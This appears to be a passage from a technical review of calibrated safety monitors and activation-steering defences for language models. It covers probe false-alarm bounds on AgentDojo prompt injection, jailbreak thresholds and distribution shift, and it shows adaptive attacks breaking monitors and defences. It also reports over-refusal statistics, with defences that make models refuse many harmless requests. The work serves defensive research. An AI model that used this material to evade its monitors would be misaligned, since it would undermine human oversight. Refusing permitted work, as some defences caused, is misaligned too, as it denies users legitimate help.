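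Some cases give several chances for a false alarm. In the AgentDojo benchmark, an attacker hides instructions in the text that an agent's tools return. Gao ran every case ten times. The ten runs share a task, so Gao counts only the highest score among the harmless runs. The table shows how the activation probes performed on new cases. All columns except the second are in per cent.

| What the probe predicts | Calibration cases | False alarms, 5% limit | Detected, 5% limit | False alarms, 10% limit | Detected, 10% limit |
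|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The input concerns a high-stakes situation | 69 | 1.0 | 50.0 | 2.0 | 64.6 |
| The model will refuse | 372 | 1.8 | 70.7 | 6.4 | 76.6 |
| The agent will follow the attacker's instruction (AgentDojo) | 100 | 0.0 | 5.3 | 18.7 | 52.6 |
| A web agent will fail its task | 23 | No valid threshold | – | No valid threshold | – |

The refusal results exclude test requests that also appeared in the training data. In AgentDojo, the threshold set for a 10% limit on false alarms produced them in 14 of 75 cases. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the chance of that many false alarms would have been about 0.17%, so the test tasks probably differed from the calibration tasks.

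These bounds limit false alarms but not missed cases. With the 5% limit, the AgentDojo probe detected only 2 of 38 cases in which the agent followed the attacker. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) similarly calibrates a steering threshold to keep the expected rate of unnecessary interventions on safe responses below a chosen limit. This limit holds no matter how poor the method's safety estimates are, but with poor estimates the calibrated threshold becomes more lenient and the method corrects fewer unsafe responses.

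To limit missed attacks, a designer has to calibrate on attacks. *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) does this for whole conversations, using scores computed from the text. Given n attack conversations and a target share γ, it uses the least strict threshold that stops at least (n+1)·γ of them before the model gives a harmful answer. For n = 60 and γ = 0.9, the threshold must stop at least 55 of the 60. A new attack then succeeds with probability at most 10%, averaged over the random choice of calibration data. With only 15 conversations, any target above 93.75% would force the system to block everything.

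The drawback is false refusals. When Zhang and colleagues allowed the system to stop 5% of harmless conversations, between 3.4% and 47.2% of attacks succeeded, depending on the dataset. Attacks written by human testers had the highest success rate.

Some calibrated thresholds lack the guarantee that their designers cite. In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) trained linear probes on layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B to predict, for example, whether the model would refuse. The probes make no prediction when their confidence is below a threshold. Ashok and May cite a conformal guarantee of 90% accuracy, but the standard theorem applies to all inputs taken together, including those without a prediction. They chose the lowest threshold at which the remaining predictions were 90% accurate on validation data, with no correction for sample size. On one task, accuracy on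 new data was 84%.

### When deployment differs from the test

Conformal guarantees assume that the calibration and deployment cases are exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability is the same in any order. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. Zhang and colleagues point out that the turns within a conversation may depend on each other, as long as whole conversations are exchangeable. The 3/n rule and Lin and Bansal's bound make the slightly stronger assumption that cases are drawn independently from the deployment distribution.

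If no input is more than w times as likely in deployment as in the test, the failure rate in deployment is at most w times the rate in the test. For w = 10, a limit of 0.42% becomes 4.2%. But w is infinite if deployment includes inputs that could never have appeared in the test. The English cap threshold excludes the average default state in 30 other languages, which suggests that a new language can introduce such inputs. A new set of tasks can also introduce them, as in AgentDojo.

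An attacker can search for inputs on which the system fails. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) used verbatim attacks to set a threshold for an agent's tool calls, with a 2% limit on violations. On attacks that were not verbatim, the violation rate averaged 4.8% and reached 60% in the worst case. When Zhang and colleagues tested Conf-Guard on attack strategies missing from its calibration data, the guarantee held in most cases but not all. A guarantee can also fail when the question itself is unchanged. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026), other agents unanimously assert a wrong answer, which lowers the model's score for the right answer enough to break a guarantee calibrated without such pressure.

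A monitor can sometimes detect that the assumption no longer holds. In *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026) reduce the hidden states of attack prompts to at most 32 dimensions and measure how far each new prompt lies from every known attack method. For each method, they calculate a p-value, roughly the share of that method's calibration prompts that lie at least as far from it. If the p-values for all known methods stay low over a series of prompts, the monitor reports a new method.

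Their short-memory version, which uses the last 12 prompts, detected 45.8% of new methods, and a version that accumulates evidence over the whole series detected 64.8%. Neither raised a false alarm in 1,835 series from a single known method. The undetected methods tended to resemble a known one in activation space. An attacker may need only one successful prompt, while these monitors need several prompts to detect a change.

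### Static and adaptive attacks

A static attack uses prompts prepared without access to the defence, so its success rate measures how well the defence stops existing attacks. An adaptive attack is optimised against the defended model, so its success rate measures how hard it is to find a prompt that works. The two rates can differ widely and both be correct. For BarrierSteer on Gemma, the static rate is 0% and the adaptive rate is 53%. The prompts that get through may be so rare that random testing never finds them, while an optimiser often does.

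Static trials can support a statistical bound if they are a fair sample of some population, but adaptive trials can't, because each attempt depends on the results of earlier ones. A successful adaptive attack proves that the defence has a weakness, while a failed one shows only that this method found none with this amount of computation.

Kaur explains when a failed attack is evidence of safety. If an attack succeeds 90% of the time on unsafe models and 10% of the time on safe ones, one failed attempt is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts in the comparison of 0.1% and 0.05% harm rates. If it succeeds 90% of the time on both, a failure provides no evidence. A tester should therefore first confirm that the attack works on the undefended model and on a defence with a known weakness. The attack should also be designed to evade the defence, unlike the adaptive attack on Hu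 and colleagues' dialogue filter.

Adaptive attacks, which are optimised against the defence they target, have substantially weakened several activation-space defences. Tran and colleagues also tested Circuit Breaker, which fine-tunes a model to divert the internal representations associated with harmful answers. On Gemma, static attacks succeeded against Circuit Breaker 9.91% of the time, while the adaptive attack succeeded 56% of the time. The adaptive attack's success rate ranged from 49% to 68% across the four models.

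### The order of tests

Testing should begin at the edited layer, where the guarantee is strongest and a check takes the least compute. The tester evaluates the barrier on the edited vector at every token, using the same numerical precision as the deployed model. Language models often run in 16-bit formats, so rounding can leave a component slightly below the threshold it should equal. A larger violation indicates a programming error, a wrong formula or a correction that stopped too early. The tester should also confirm that ordinary harmless states satisfy the constraint, since a merged safe set can be empty.

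Later layers may cancel the edit, so the tester can next train a probe at each of them and compare its scores with and without steering. The comparison should cover several steering strengths. McKenzie and colleagues found that weak steering had hardly any effect and strong steering made the text incoherent, while models resisted steering at intermediate strengths, which varied between features.

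Harm in the output is worth measuring only after that, first under static attacks and then under adaptive ones. If harm falls even though the constraint fails at the edited layer, something other than the invariance guarantee must explain the drop. The tester should report the number of separate behaviours as well as the number of prompts. The tester should also not judge the output only with the classifier that labelled the training data. Tran and colleagues used the same HarmBench classifier for both, so BarrierSteer may have learned some of the classifier's mistakes.

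The remaining tests measure refusals of harmless requests, loss of ability and delay, using the same settings as the attack tests. Two other methods in Tran and colleagues' comparison reduced attack success but did poorly on some of these tests. ReFT-r1, which learns a single direction for editing activations, reduced static attack success on Qwen2-1.5B from 23.89% to 4.17%, but the model then refused 76.93% of harmless prompts. Self-Reminder, which only adds safety instructions to the prompt, cut the adaptive attack's success on Llama2-7B from 72% to 2%, about as low as with BarrierSteer, but refusals of harmless prompts rose from 41.6% to 68% and accuracy in mathematics fell from 20.92% to 9.55%. Delay should be measured over whole responses, because the time per steered token does not show how often the method steers.
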